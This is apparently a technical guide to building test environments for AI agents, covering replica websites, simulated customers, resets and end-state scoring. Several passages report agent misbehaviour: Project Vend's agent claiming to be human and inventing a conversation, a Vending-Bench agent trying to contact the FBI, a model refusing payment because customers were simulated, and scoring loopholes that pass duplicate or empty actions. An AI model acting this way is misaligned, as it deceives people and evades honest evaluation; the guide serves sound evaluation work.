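Some of the live scores may also come from another team's earlier runs, in which case changes in the websites or the test software could account for part of the difference. Two of the scores, 52.6 and 74.1, appear elsewhere in the same paper as figures reported by another team, and there 74.1 is the score of a model called OpenWebRL-4B.

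The project did measure the effect of one common omission, the login step. Like many controlled tests, WebArena normally starts with the agent already logged in. The team ran four small models on 226 of its tasks, first with automatic login and then with only a username and password. Without automatic login, success fell by 1.8 to 4.9 points but the order of the models stayed the same, so skipping the login inflated the scores without affecting the choice of model.

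Training gives indirect evidence that the replicas resemble real sites. A small model trained only on WebHarbor's replicas scored 81.2% on live WebVoyager, although its training included none of the benchmark's 15 sites. A model trained on live sites from the same starting point scored 74.1%. Skills learned on the replicas therefore carry over to the live web, even if replica scores don't exactly match live ones.

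### Simulated customers

The refund agent also talks to customers, and most controlled tests replace them with a user simulator. Two 2026 studies checked this substitution in τ-bench by giving people the simulator's instructions.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for 165 airline and retail tasks. Each participant read a task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chatted with the agent as the customer. Three separate groups covered all the tasks. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

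The simulators made the agent's job easier by giving more information at the start, complaining less and writing more politely. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. In the refund task, a simulator might begin with the customer's full name, email address and order number, while a person might write "still waiting for my money" and leave the agent to find out which order they meant.

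However, the agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models not following the task instructions. For example, one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A simulator can therefore make a test harder without making it more realistic, and a success rate close to the one with real people isn't enough to validate the simulator.

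*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used fewer tasks but a wider range of people. The researchers ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successful runs from zero to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of these tasks with the same agent.

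Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, the success rate with the simulator was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, which seems close. However, the average hides large errors in both directions. On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On those with a 60% success rate in simulation, it managed only 39.0%. To stop such errors from cancelling out, the researchers used a measure called expected calibration error:

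ECE = Σ wₖ |Hₖ − Sₖ|

Hₖ and Sₖ are the success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level k, and wₖ is the share of human conversations at that level. The error was 15.1 points for Americans.

Part of the surprising result on the hardest tasks may come from how they were selected. If an agent succeeds on a task one time in five on average, it will still fail five times in a row about 33% of the time, so the agent was probably just unlucky on some of the "impossible" tasks. Chance doesn't as easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because good and bad luck in the original runs should roughly balance near the middle of the scale.

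The simulator also represented some groups better than others. The success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English, almost the same as in simulation, but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A shop that tested only with the simulator would miss this 11-point difference.

Both studies found that simulators can make an agent look better than it is, but they disagree on how general the effect is. Zhou and colleagues found inflation with most simulators, while Seshadri and colleagues found that the direction of the error depended on the difficulty of the task. The studies used different agents, and the second included three tasks, out of 18, that its agent had always failed in simulation. A simulator can only underestimate success on such tasks. In the second study, results also depended on the choice of simulator. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent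 succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

In both studies, people acted out written instructions, so they too were imitating real shoppers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of the failures to the participant alone, compared with 40% to the simulated user alone in a matching set. Some of those participants may have misread or ignored a detail on the instruction sheet. Real customers can also be confused, but they don't need a sheet to know what they bought.

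The scoring code's results can also differ from people's judgments of whether a task succeeded. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as passes. Either verdict can be wrong, because customers can be satisfied with a wrong refund and τ-bench's answer keys contain errors. The shop has to decide whether it wants the copy to predict customers' judgments or the scoring code's results.

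Neither study had people test a range of agents, so the results don't show whether the simulators rank agents correctly. The rankings could be right even if the scores are wrong, unless the simulators favor agents that do well with polite customers who supply every detail.

### A simulated business and a real shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has run the same kind of business in simulation and in reality. The simulated version, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gave agents $500 and a vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agents had to find suppliers, order products by email, set prices and restock. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers. A formula calculated customers' purchases from the day of the week, the weather and GPT-4o's estimates of each product's normal price, normal daily sales and how strongly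 sales respond to price.

The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged a final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, while a person who tried the task once ended with $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In Claude's shortest run, it tried to stock products that hadn't arrived yet, announced that the business had closed, and then tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee was still leaving its account.

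In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

The shop lost money, often in ways the simulation couldn't produce. Employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free products. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that employees could get the same drink for free from the fridge next to the shop. Anthropic suggests that the model's training to be helpful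 made it too willing to agree to requests. Customers in *Vending-Bench* could respond to a price but couldn't ask for a lower one, so the simulation didn't reveal this weakness.

The simulation did give some warning of another problem. Over long runs, its agents lost track of events and became caught up in emergencies they had invented. In the real shop, the agent described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah, claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer.

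The two tests differ too much to calculate a correlation between their results. The real shop used different tools and a model that isn't in *Vending-Bench*'s results, and many of its customers were AI company employees trying to make it misbehave. The comparison is still useful for showing what the simulation left out.

Real environments also change during a test. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a requirement to research prices before quoting them. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, but Anthropic notes that its employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement. The agents remained easy to mislead in other ways. They were ready to contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

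Andon Labs has used its real shops to improve the simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the newer version draws on lessons from real deployments and adds dishonest suppliers and delivery problems. In a 2026 talk, also called *Vending-Bench*, Petersson described turning the operating records of real shops and cafés into repeatable tests. Real deployments still produce mistakes that a designer would be unlikely to anticipate. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) describes an Andon Labs agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. A simulated café would reveal this mistake only if its designer had specified the kitchen equipment.

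### When a model recognizes the test

A copy can mispredict real performance even if every page and tool works like the original, because the agent may recognize that it is in a test. According to slides from the same talk, published by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), models behave differently in simulation. In one example, Claude Fable 5 cited its customers being simulated as a reason not to pay them. An agent that reasons this way in the refund task would fail on the copy but might pay real customers correctly.

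Project Vend provided a less clear example in 2025. The agent found out that its instructions were wrong about parts of its situation, such as saying it used email when it was using Slack. This happened around the time it claimed to be human, but Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. Both examples are anecdotes, so they don't show how often recognition changes a result, and a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behavior.

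An agent's recognition that it is being tested adds an error of unknown size and direction to ordinary test results, and it can undermine the conclusion of a safety test. Safety tests often use invented situations because giving an agent a real chance to defraud a customer could cause harm. An agent that behaves well in such a test may be honest, or it may have recognized the test and would act differently with real money. An agent that behaves badly may be dishonest, or it may have concluded that nobody could be harmed. Recognition can also distort comparisons between models, because a model that spots tests more often could look safer or more dangerous for that reason alone.

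The slides suggest making simulations more realistic or testing in the real world. Realism should help when a simulation contains obvious clues that it is a test, such as a customer called "Test User" or a mailbox with a single message in it. The shop can measure how much those clues matter by running the same refund task with and without them and comparing how often the agent breaks the rules. If the rates differ, the version with the clues is a poor guide to real behavior. If they are the same, the agent may be ignoring the clues or may recognize both versions as tests. Only supervised trials on the live system can rule out the second possibility, and even they could miss misbehavior that happens only when the agent is unsupervised.

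### Calibrating on a small live sample

The shop can correct the copy's scores with a small number of live trials. Suppose the agent passes 84% of 500 refund tasks on the copy. Employees then place 40 real orders and request refunds, with a person approving each payment, and the shop recreates the same orders on the copy. The agent passes 26 live (65%) and 32 on the copy (80%). The copy's pass rate is 15 points higher, so the shop can estimate the live pass rate for all 500 tasks at 84 − 15 = 69%. With 40 orders, chance could easily move this correction by ten points, so it is more useful as a warning that the copy may be too easy than as a precise forecast.

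Each agent needs its own correction, because WebHarbor's replicas inflated one agent's score by 4.4 points and another's by 18.8. The live sample also needs to include both easy and hard tasks, because the errors that Seshadri and colleagues measured changed direction with difficulty. For simulated users, Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend comparing agents broadly with a simulator, having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and level of difficulty, and reporting whether the ranking holds. They haven't published a trial of this procedure.

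Live records can also help correct the copy. Li and colleagues replayed recorded commands in SIMPLER and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it moved like the real one. On the Coke can task, the rank violation was 0.031 with the fitted settings, and 0.070 and 0.100 with two less accurate sets. The shop can similarly send recorded payment calls to its replica and correct any reply that differs from the recorded one.

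Simulated users are harder to correct. Seshadri and colleagues report that telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for the groups it had represented worst. But when Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their findings on 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits became more human while its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. A tester who changes the simulator's instructions should compare its behavior with that of people again.

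In robotics, briefly training the models on demonstrations in the simulator has also made simulated results better predictors of real ones. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports that this raised REALM's Spearman correlation with real results from 0.70 to 0.875 and halved the rank violation to 0.015. The training reduces the penalty for being unfamiliar with the simulator, a penalty unrelated to real ability. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. After 20, the models' pattern of weaknesses matched the real one less well than it had without any training, probably because they had overfitted to the simulator's tasks.

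### Testing on several versions of a site

A copy matched to today's website may stop predicting live results once the website is redesigned. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured how much a redesign can affect scores by building an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modeled on different periods of web design. The content and the 231 goals stayed the same, so any change in the score came from the version.

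The effect depended on how the agent read the page. Depending on the version, Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, completed 2.6% to 21.4% of the tasks when it worked from screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links, and 20.4% to 27.8% when it read the page's code.

Changing the version could also change the models' ranking. With labeled screenshots, another open model, Gemma-3 12B, beat Qwen on the first three versions and lost to it on the last three. A tester who built only one version would have chosen Gemma or Qwen with some confidence, depending on the version.

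Ishmam and Marino also found that training on one version can make an agent worse on others. Training the text model Qwen-3 4B on the oldest designs lowered its score on the fifth version from 18.8% to 9.7%, though it scored 23.0% on the oldest designs themselves. Training it on five versions raised its score on the sixth, which was left out of training, from 23.0% to 29.7%. All these models are small and failed most of the tasks, so a redesign may affect stronger agents less.

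Varied versions show how sensitive an agent is to change, but they don't replace a faithful copy. Ishmam and Marino didn't compare their scores with results on live sites. When Li and colleagues averaged results over many randomly altered scenes instead of matching the real one, the rank violation rose from 0.056 to 0.143. The shop could use a copy of its current pages to estimate next month's pass rate. It could then use a few redesigned versions to check whether its preferred agent would still rank first after a redesign.

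## Setting the starting state, checking the end state and resetting

Suppose the shop adds a second task, in which the agent reports how much the shop has refunded this month. The payment service starts with $310.00 in refunds, so the answer key is $310.00. If the harness has just run the refund for order 1047 and hasn't restored the payment service, the right answer is now $358.75. An agent that adds correctly fails, unless the earlier refund didn't go through. An agent that completes 80% of refunds and always adds correctly would therefore score 20% on the second task, and an agent that was better at refunds would score even lower.

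For every trial, the harness builds the starting state from a fixed recipe, waits until every service is ready, runs the agent, reads the end state and restores the starting state. These steps depend on a complete list of what a trial can change.

### Listing the state and writing the recipe

Besides the order, the charge and the mailbox, the list should include the less obvious state in this table.

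| State | What a trial can leave there | What can go wrong in the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| Browser profile | A login, a cached page, saved form entries | The agent skips the login or reads an old order page |
| Caches and search indexes | An outdated copy of the order list | The order page shows "paid" but the search results show "refunded" |
| Background jobs | A receipt that the shop sends ten minutes after each refund | The receipt appears in the new trial's sent folder |
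| Number counters | The next free refund number | A scoring script looks for refund 12 and finds refund 13 |
| The agent's working files | Notes, downloads, scripts | The next agent finds the last one's work |
| Outside accounts | Refunds in the payment company's test mode | The monthly total keeps growing |

The recipe is a script and the data it loads, and it should give the exact version of each part. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 116 tasks on a simulated Android phone, fixes the phone model, the Android version and the version of every app. Its apps were also chosen because they need no login and keep their data on the phone, so there are no outside accounts to restore. *AndroidLab* (2024), another phone benchmark, packages the screen size, the Android version and the apps' existing contents into one stored image.

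The data in different services must also agree. In *OSWorld 2.0*, annotators build each task around one invented user, so that names, dates and amounts match across emails, bank records and files. If the shop's database lists order 1047 at $48.75 and the payment service holds a charge of $47.85, the agent faces a harder task than the tester intended.

Recipes that download their data can stop working. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results for only 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified, a repaired version of WebArena, because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that the researchers couldn't download. The shop should store every data file with the recipe.

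Testing from a single starting state can give a misleading picture of what an agent can do. AndroidWorld generates names, dates and other details from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same starting state. With three seeds, the same agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. Rawles and colleagues also ran selected tasks 20 times with one seed and 20 times with varying seeds. With the single seed, the agent seemed unable to do some tasks that it often completed with other seeds. The shop could prepare 20 versions of the refund task, make each one exactly restorable, and test every agent on all 20.

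Generated states need checking because a random combination can make a task impossible. AndroidWorld's setup code clears the relevant databases and inserts the records a task needs. However, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that no automated step checks beforehand that every generated state is workable.

Using the official setup code doesn't guarantee the same environment. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a score of 100% on AndroidWorld. The official code set up and checked each task, but the trials ran on a mixture of cloud emulators with Android 14, real phones with Android 17 and the standard emulator with Android 13. The mixture may not have affected the score much. When Rawles and colleagues moved their own agent to an older phone model with Android 12, it scored 28.4%, well within the range for different seeds. Still,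 one agent's result on one other device doesn't rule out an effect on a different agent.

### Waiting until the environment is ready

A server can be running before the program on it can respond to requests. ServiceNow's *Environments*, part of the documentation for WebArena Verified, tells testers to allow about 30 seconds for the shop's administration site and two to three minutes for the first start of the discussion forum. If the harness starts the agent earlier, the agent's first observation may be an error page.

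In a *setup race*, a setup command arrives before the program that should receive it has loaded. In one OSWorld task, the agent must copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. The setup script opens the document in LibreOffice Writer and presses the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to move the cursor to the ninth line. If Writer is still loading, the key presses may have no effect, leaving the cursor on the first line. An agent that then correctly pastes the screenshot at the cursor fails the task. In the results, this looks like the agent's mistake, but a screenshot taken just before the agent's first action would show that the cursor was already in the wrong place.

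XLANG Lab fixed such races by making the setup script wait until the command that opens a file has finished, instead of carrying on at once. The lab also adjusted the pauses between setup actions for different sizes of rented machine. Part of the delay came from Amazon's cloud service, which restores a stored disk by fetching each piece of data only when a program first needs it. LibreOffice could take a minute to open for the first time. The lab cut the stored disk from 50 to 25 GB and adjusted the disk speed.

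A fixed pause can be too short on a slow machine and too long on a fast one, so it is better to test for a condition. ServiceNow's *Environment Control* describes a small program inside each of WebArena Verified's website containers. The harness can use it to check whether the site is working, start a reset, and keep checking until the site is ready or a time limit expires.

Pages also take time to settle after each action. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that counts the page's unfinished network requests and shows the agent the new page only after a quiet period, such as half a second with no requests. If the page never settles, the harness gets an explicit error. However, the server may still be working after the network goes quiet, for example updating a search index.

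The most reliable check is for the exact state the task needs. Before the refund task, the harness can confirm that order 1047 reads "paid" in the database and on the web page, that the payment service has one charge and no refund for that order, and that the customer's request is in the mailbox. If any check fails, the harness should record an infrastructure failure instead of starting the agent.

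### Seven ways to reset

Most of the methods below replace the changed state with a stored copy. The last one reverses the changes.

| Method | Steps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New container from an image | Delete the container, start another from the stored image, wait for the program to load | Data that the container keeps on a separate disk; the agent's browser |
| Database reseeding | Stop all writing, replace the data with a saved copy, clear caches, restart the program | Uploaded files, search indexes, queued jobs |
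| Virtual-machine snapshot | Set up a whole machine once and save it; after each trial, discard the used machine and start from the saved one | Anything on another server |
| Copy-on-write clone | Store one base copy, give each trial a clone that records only its own changes, delete the clone | The same things as a new container |
| Saved process memory | Pause the running programs, save their memory and the disk together, resume from that point | Clocks and outside connections, which have moved on |
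| Separate state per user identity | Label the trial's session, load starting data for that label, delete it afterwards | Anything that sessions share, such as stock levels |
| Undoing changes through the interface | Record what setup creates, delete or reverse the changes after the trial, search for leftovers | Logs, sent messages, changes that nobody foresaw |

A container packages a program with its files and runs it separately from other programs on the same computer. Testers usually run containers with Docker. Creating a new container from a stored image is a simple and thorough way to reset an environment, but WebArena's images are very large. ServiceNow has cut the shop's image from 117 to 17.8 GB and GitLab's from 155 to 34 GB, without removing content or functions.

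*Reseeding* a database replaces its data and leaves the program in place. WebHarbor's replicas suit this method because each one keeps its records in SQLite, which stores a database in a single file. Resets in *WebHarbor* took 6.68 seconds on average, with a median of 6.00, and 90% took no more than 9.00 seconds. Resets would therefore add about 34 minutes to a run of the benchmark's 306 test tasks if the trials ran one after another. The reset times include moving data and managing the machines, which may explain why starting a replica from scratch took only slightly longer, at 7.43 seconds on average. Sites with more than one data store need more care. WebArena Verified's forum, for example, has one archive for the database and another for users' pictures, so a script that restored only the first could leave posts with the wrong pictures.

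*Copy-on-write* cloning saves time and storage because a new clone shares the base copy's data and stores only what a program changes. Docker also uses copy-on-write, but it copies whole files. WebArena's shop changes one file of several gigabytes at every start, so Docker copies the entire file each time. Lu and colleagues used Incus, container software that supports file systems that copy only the changed blocks within a file.

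| To launch one copy of WebArena's shop | Incus | Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.78 seconds | 8.96 seconds |
| New storage | 28 MiB | 6.78 GiB |
| Memory | 1.74 GiB | 1.63 GiB |

Running 200 copies at once would take about 5.5 GiB of storage with Incus and 1.3 TiB with Docker. Lu and colleagues describe the startup as "sub-second", but they measured 1.78 seconds. They launched ten copies and timed only the last eight, when much of the data was already in memory, so a first launch will probably take longer. Their times and WebHarbor's cover different operations on different machines, so they don't show which system resets faster.

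Virtual-machine snapshots reset more of a single computer's state than other methods do, including browser profiles, desktop settings and stray files. They suit tests like OSWorld, where an agent might change any of these. However, each starting state requires a large stored disk, and XLANG Lab found that programs ran slowly after a restore.

Saving the memory of running programs lets a trial start in the middle of a task. The shop could save the state after the agent has found order 1047 but before it has acted on it, then run 20 continuations to see how often the agent refunds the wrong amount. The harness must save the agent's conversation at the same moment. Lu and colleagues recommend cloning running containers for this kind of branching but give no timings. A resumed program may continue with an expired login or repeat a "random" number that another clone has already used.

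One running website can serve many trials if it keeps separate state for each session. The company Scale offers synthetic websites that work this way. The harness requests a session, names a set of starting data and opens the site with that session's ID. A reset reloads the data for that session only. This avoids restarting the server, but the website's developer must attach the session ID to every record. If a shop's refund list ignored the ID, each agent would see every other agent's refunds.

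Testers need the last method when someone else runs the server. *WorkArena* (2024) presents 33 kinds of office task, such as ordering a laptop or filling in a form, on the business platform ServiceNow. Testers can't replace the instances, which ServiceNow hosts, with a stored image, so each trial ends with cleanup code and a check for anything left behind. AndroidWorld also has cleanup code for every task, but its testers control the phone, so they can correct an app's database directly.

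Cleanup code undoes only the changes its author expected. If an agent refunds order 1074 instead of order 1047, a script that reverses refunds for order 1047 will leave the mistaken refund in place. The shop can install all three of its services in containers or one virtual machine, so it should restore them from stored copies instead. It should also stop and restore all three together. Otherwise, a payment notice from the last trial could arrive after the orders database has been restored and change the order from "paid" back to "refunded".

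### Shared servers and parallel trials

WebArena's testers have usually restored the servers between agents but not between tasks, so changes made during one task can affect later ones. To limit this, BrowserGym's description of the benchmark lists which tasks must run before others. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues say this ordering limits WebArena to two to four tasks at a time, although a single laptop could otherwise run up to 20. The AI Alliance's *WebArena Verified* entry in a public registry of benchmarks also sets the limit at four.

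Running tasks in a fixed order prevents known conflicts but doesn't give every agent the same starting state. By the 500th task, one agent may have added a dozen wrong comments to the forum while another has added none. The second agent then gets a cleaner site because it did better on earlier tasks, so the trials are no longer independent.

Trials running in parallel on one server can interfere with each other even if each task would work alone. Lu and colleagues describe an earlier training system in which several agents shared an online shop, so one agent could find a product in its cart that another had added. In the shop's test, an agent might count the month's refunds while another issued one, and the right answer would depend on which finished first. The simplest remedy is to give each trial its own copy of all three services, which is practical because clones use few resources.

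### Testing the reset

Five checks can reveal faults in the setup, the reset or the scoring code before the shop spends money on model calls.

A null run tests an agent that does nothing, which must fail. If it passes the refund task, either the last trial's refund is still there or the scoring code is too lenient. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which τ-bench scored empty responses as successes on some tasks. Null runs should also include an agent that claims success without doing anything, since some scoring code checks only the reply.

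A reference run, in which a script follows a known correct solution, must pass. For its programming tasks, *APEX-SWE* (2026) requires that a human-written solution pass every check. In the shop, testers should run the reference solution, reset, do a null run, reset again and repeat the reference solution. If a refund survives the first reset, the null run may pass. If a refund survives the second reset, the payment service will probably reject the repeated refund, and the reference run will fail.

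*Changed order.* The shop can run the reference solutions for all its tasks in one order and then in reverse. Without a reset, the monthly total is right if it is calculated before the refund and wrong if it is calculated after, so testing only the first of these orders would miss the fault. The two runs put every pair of tasks in both orders, so they catch any leftover that lasts until the affected task begins. A few random orders are still worth running, because a task in between might hide the leftover.

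A *state fingerprint* is a short code calculated from a large amount of data, which almost certainly changes if any of the data does. The harness exports every table and file in a fixed order, removes fields that are supposed to vary, such as login tokens, and calculates a code for each service. It does this once for the original starting state and again after every reset. If only the payment service's code has changed, the tester knows to look there. A fingerprint can't detect changes in anything missing from the list of state, though running the tasks in a different order might reveal them.

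*Replayed actions.* BrowserGym includes a program that repeats the actions from an earlier trial and shows any differences between what the agent saw then and what it would see now. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues recommend looking at the first few steps, before the two trials diverge. The comparison can reveal a stale cache that a fingerprint of the database would miss.

Scoring code can also be tested with the right solution to a slightly different task. For example, refunding order 1048 should fail the check for order 1047. Abrich tried 118 such near matches on WorkArena and AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps. Each differed in one detail, such as an amount or a recipient, and the scoring code rejected all of them.

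### Scoring the end state

End-state scoring compares the state after a trial with the state before it. If D(S₀, S₁) is the list of differences between the starting state S₀ and the end state S₁, the agent passes when

D(S₀, S₁) = D*

where D* is the list of changes that the task calls for. In the refund task, D* has three entries: a new refund of $48.75 for order 1047, a change of that order's status from "paid" to "refunded", and a new message in the sent folder. In the monthly-total task, D* is empty and the harness checks the agent's answer separately. The comparison has to ignore details that can vary, such as the time of the refund, and some tasks need several acceptable lists. The shop might also allow the agent to add a note to the order, for example.

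Most benchmarks check only part of the end state. AndroidWorld usually checks for particular files or database rows. Rawles and colleagues prefer this to checking the screen because a new layout doesn't affect the stored data. In a task with two parts, each part is worth half a point, so an agent that saves a note but doesn't text it to the right number scores 0.5.

If the scoring code checks only for the expected change, it can miss an extra one. Abrich took correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks and repeated the last action in each. In most cases, this had no measurable effect or the scoring code rejected it. In six cases, it produced an unwanted duplicate and the agent still passed. In three of these, a coworker received two requests for the same share of a dinner bill, and in the other three, a song was added to a queue twice. The code checked that each expected item existed but not how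 many there were. After Abrich changed it to count the items, it rejected all six duplicates and still accepted all six correct solutions.

WorkArena's scoring code failed to catch a different kind of unwanted change. Abrich filled in a form correctly but also entered a value in a field that the task hadn't mentioned. WorkArena has a check for this, but it keeps the evidence in the web page, and submitting the form usually loads a new page and erases it. All 36 valid runs with an extra field passed when the harness scored them once, after submission.

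Scoring after every entry caught the extra field if it came first. But a text field registers a change only when the user moves to another part of the page, so when an extra text or reference field (one that links to another record) came last, all eight runs still passed. A repaired version that kept the evidence outside the page rejected all 12 altered forms and accepted all 12 correct ones.

Abrich designed these errors after reading the scoring code, so the results don't show how often real agents benefit from them. In AppWorld's published trials from 2024, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request made the same call twice, and all 29 failed anyway. A duplicate refund would cost the shop money, though, so the shop's scoring code should count refunds and check that every other order is unchanged.

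Checks also sometimes fail an agent that did the work. Abrich cites a review of 150 failures from five benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena, in which 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong.

### What changed in WebArena Verified

In the original WebArena, Zhou and colleagues used a script to check tasks that changed a site. It looked up the result in the database, through the site's API or on the page. For questions, the code compared the agent's text with a stored answer. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a harder benchmark built on the same sites, describes three kinds of comparison: an exact match, a check that the answer contains the expected text, and a language model's judgment of whether the two mean the same thing.

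Checking an answer by searching for text inside it can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. If the shop's check searched for "310.00", it would accept "$1,310.00" and "either $310.00 or $358.75" but reject "$310".

*WebArena Verified* reports a review of all 812 tasks. Its developers rewrote ambiguous instructions, corrected faulty checks and replaced text matching with comparisons that recognize data types, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. Agents now return a structured answer with separate fields for the kind of task, the outcome and any data. For tasks that change a site, the code checks the effect on the server. In tests with one agent, these changes reduced wrongly failed trials by about 11%.

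The new format also removes some false passes. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of an agent that should report data but only opens the page that contains it. The old code passed the agent for reaching the page, and the new code fails it for not returning the data.

The released software checks the server indirectly, by reading a recording of the browser's requests and the server's replies, as ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* explains. For the refund task, it might look for a request to refund order 1047 with the right amount and a reply that reported success. This check still works if the page layout changes, and testers can rescore an old trial without starting the website.

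But a recorded request doesn't prove the final state. The server might accept a refund request and then fail to save the refund. The software can also accept a trial if any one request matches, so a second, identical refund could go unnoticed. And an agent that works through a site's programming interface may leave no browser recording. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares agents of both kinds on 581 tasks. It uses the corrected instructions from WebArena Verified but keeps many of the original result checks, which work for either kind of agent. The shop owns its test database, so it should read the refund from there and keep the recording to help explain failures.

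A score on WebArena Verified Hard is ambiguous without the version, because the paper's abstract describes a selection of 137 tasks while the project's website gives 258. The software helps by recording its version number and a fingerprint of both the scoring code and the tasks with every result.

### When an action can't be undone

The shop can reverse a refund by charging the customer again, but this doesn't restore the starting state. The balance returns to its old value, but the account gains two entries and the customer may get two notices from the bank. A sent email is even harder to undo than a refund.

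The safest solution is to replace only the part that has permanent effects, as with the shop's payment replica. The programming tasks in APEX-SWE use a temporary database and local stand-ins for outside services. About a third of the tasks include MailHog, which stores outgoing email for inspection instead of delivering it.

If the test has to include the payment company's own system, each trial needs a fresh order and charge. Refunds from earlier trials stay in the account, so the scoring code must compare the account with its state just before the trial. For the monthly-total task, the harness reads the total just before the agent starts and uses it as the answer key, whether it is $310.00 or $358.75. No other trial should use the account until the agent has finished.

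The harness can also stop the agent just before the permanent step. In the system by Lu and colleagues, the page can highlight the button the agent is about to press so that a person can intervene. The shop could record the proposed refund, check the order number and amount, and end the trial there. This test shows whether the agent would have sent the right request, but not what it does if the payment service rejects it. If the harness falsely reports that the refund went through and lets the agent continue, the agent may look up the payment, find no refund and try again.

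For the few supervised trials on employees' real orders, the shop should send email only to addresses it controls and set a limit on refunds in the payment account, where the agent can't change it by mistake. No two of these trials will start from exactly the same state, so the shop should save the account's contents before and after each one.

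## Controlling time, network access and randomness

Suppose the shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase, and the customer placed order 1047 on March 1. An engineer saves the starting state on March 20, and the agent passes the test by issuing the refund. On April 10, the engineer restores the same state, and the agent refuses the refund because the 30 days are over. The agent has followed the policy, but the scoring code fails it. A fingerprint of the restored state would still match the original, because no file or record has changed.

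A reset also doesn't control what the agent can reach or how chance affects the trial. An agent with internet access can read pages that didn't exist last week. Even from the same starting state, the model may take a different action, and a simulated customer may give a different answer.

### Tasks that expire

Some OSWorld tasks asked agents to make reservations on live websites, and these tasks stopped working as dates passed or places became unavailable. During the 2025 repairs, XLANG Lab extended booking periods from four months to eight or more, moved one reservation from Albion Basin to Diamond, and added date ranges to some instructions. Even with a longer booking period, a task that asks for a fixed date such as June 12 will eventually expire. Asking for "the second Friday of next month" instead can keep the task valid for years, provided that the scoring code works out the same date.

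XLANG Lab also had to improve those calculations, which can go wrong around midnight. Suppose the shop's agent has to email every customer whose refund period ends tomorrow. The trial starts at 11:58 p.m. on March 20, and the agent correctly emails the customers whose period ends on March 21. The scoring code runs at 12:04 a.m., so it checks for emails to the March 22 customers instead. A scoring machine in another time zone can cause the same error at any hour. To prevent both problems, the harness should calculate the date once, from the clock the agent sees, and save it with the answer key before the trial starts.

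The shop's monthly-total task has the same weakness. With the same starting state, the correct answer changes from $310.00 to $0.00 on the first day of the next month.

### Frozen and shifted clocks

On a controlled copy, the tester can set the date instead of rewriting the task. *ProgramDistill* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents restore missing functions in 26 web applications, does this by shifting the clock. Each recorded sequence of actions includes the application's time at recording. For a replay, the harness subtracts the computer's current time from the recorded time and adds the result to every time the application reads. In the refund task, the result on April 10 would be minus 21 days. The clock then runs forward at normal speed.

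The harness has to apply the same shift to the server, the database and the clock in the browser page. If it shifted only the server, the order page might hide the refund button because the browser's clock was set to April, even though the server would have accepted the refund.

Freezing the clock is simpler and gives every record the same timestamp in every trial, but anything that waits for time to pass will wait forever. The receipt that the shop sends ten minutes after a refund would never go out. Two refunds would also have identical times, so a search for "the latest refund" could return either one.

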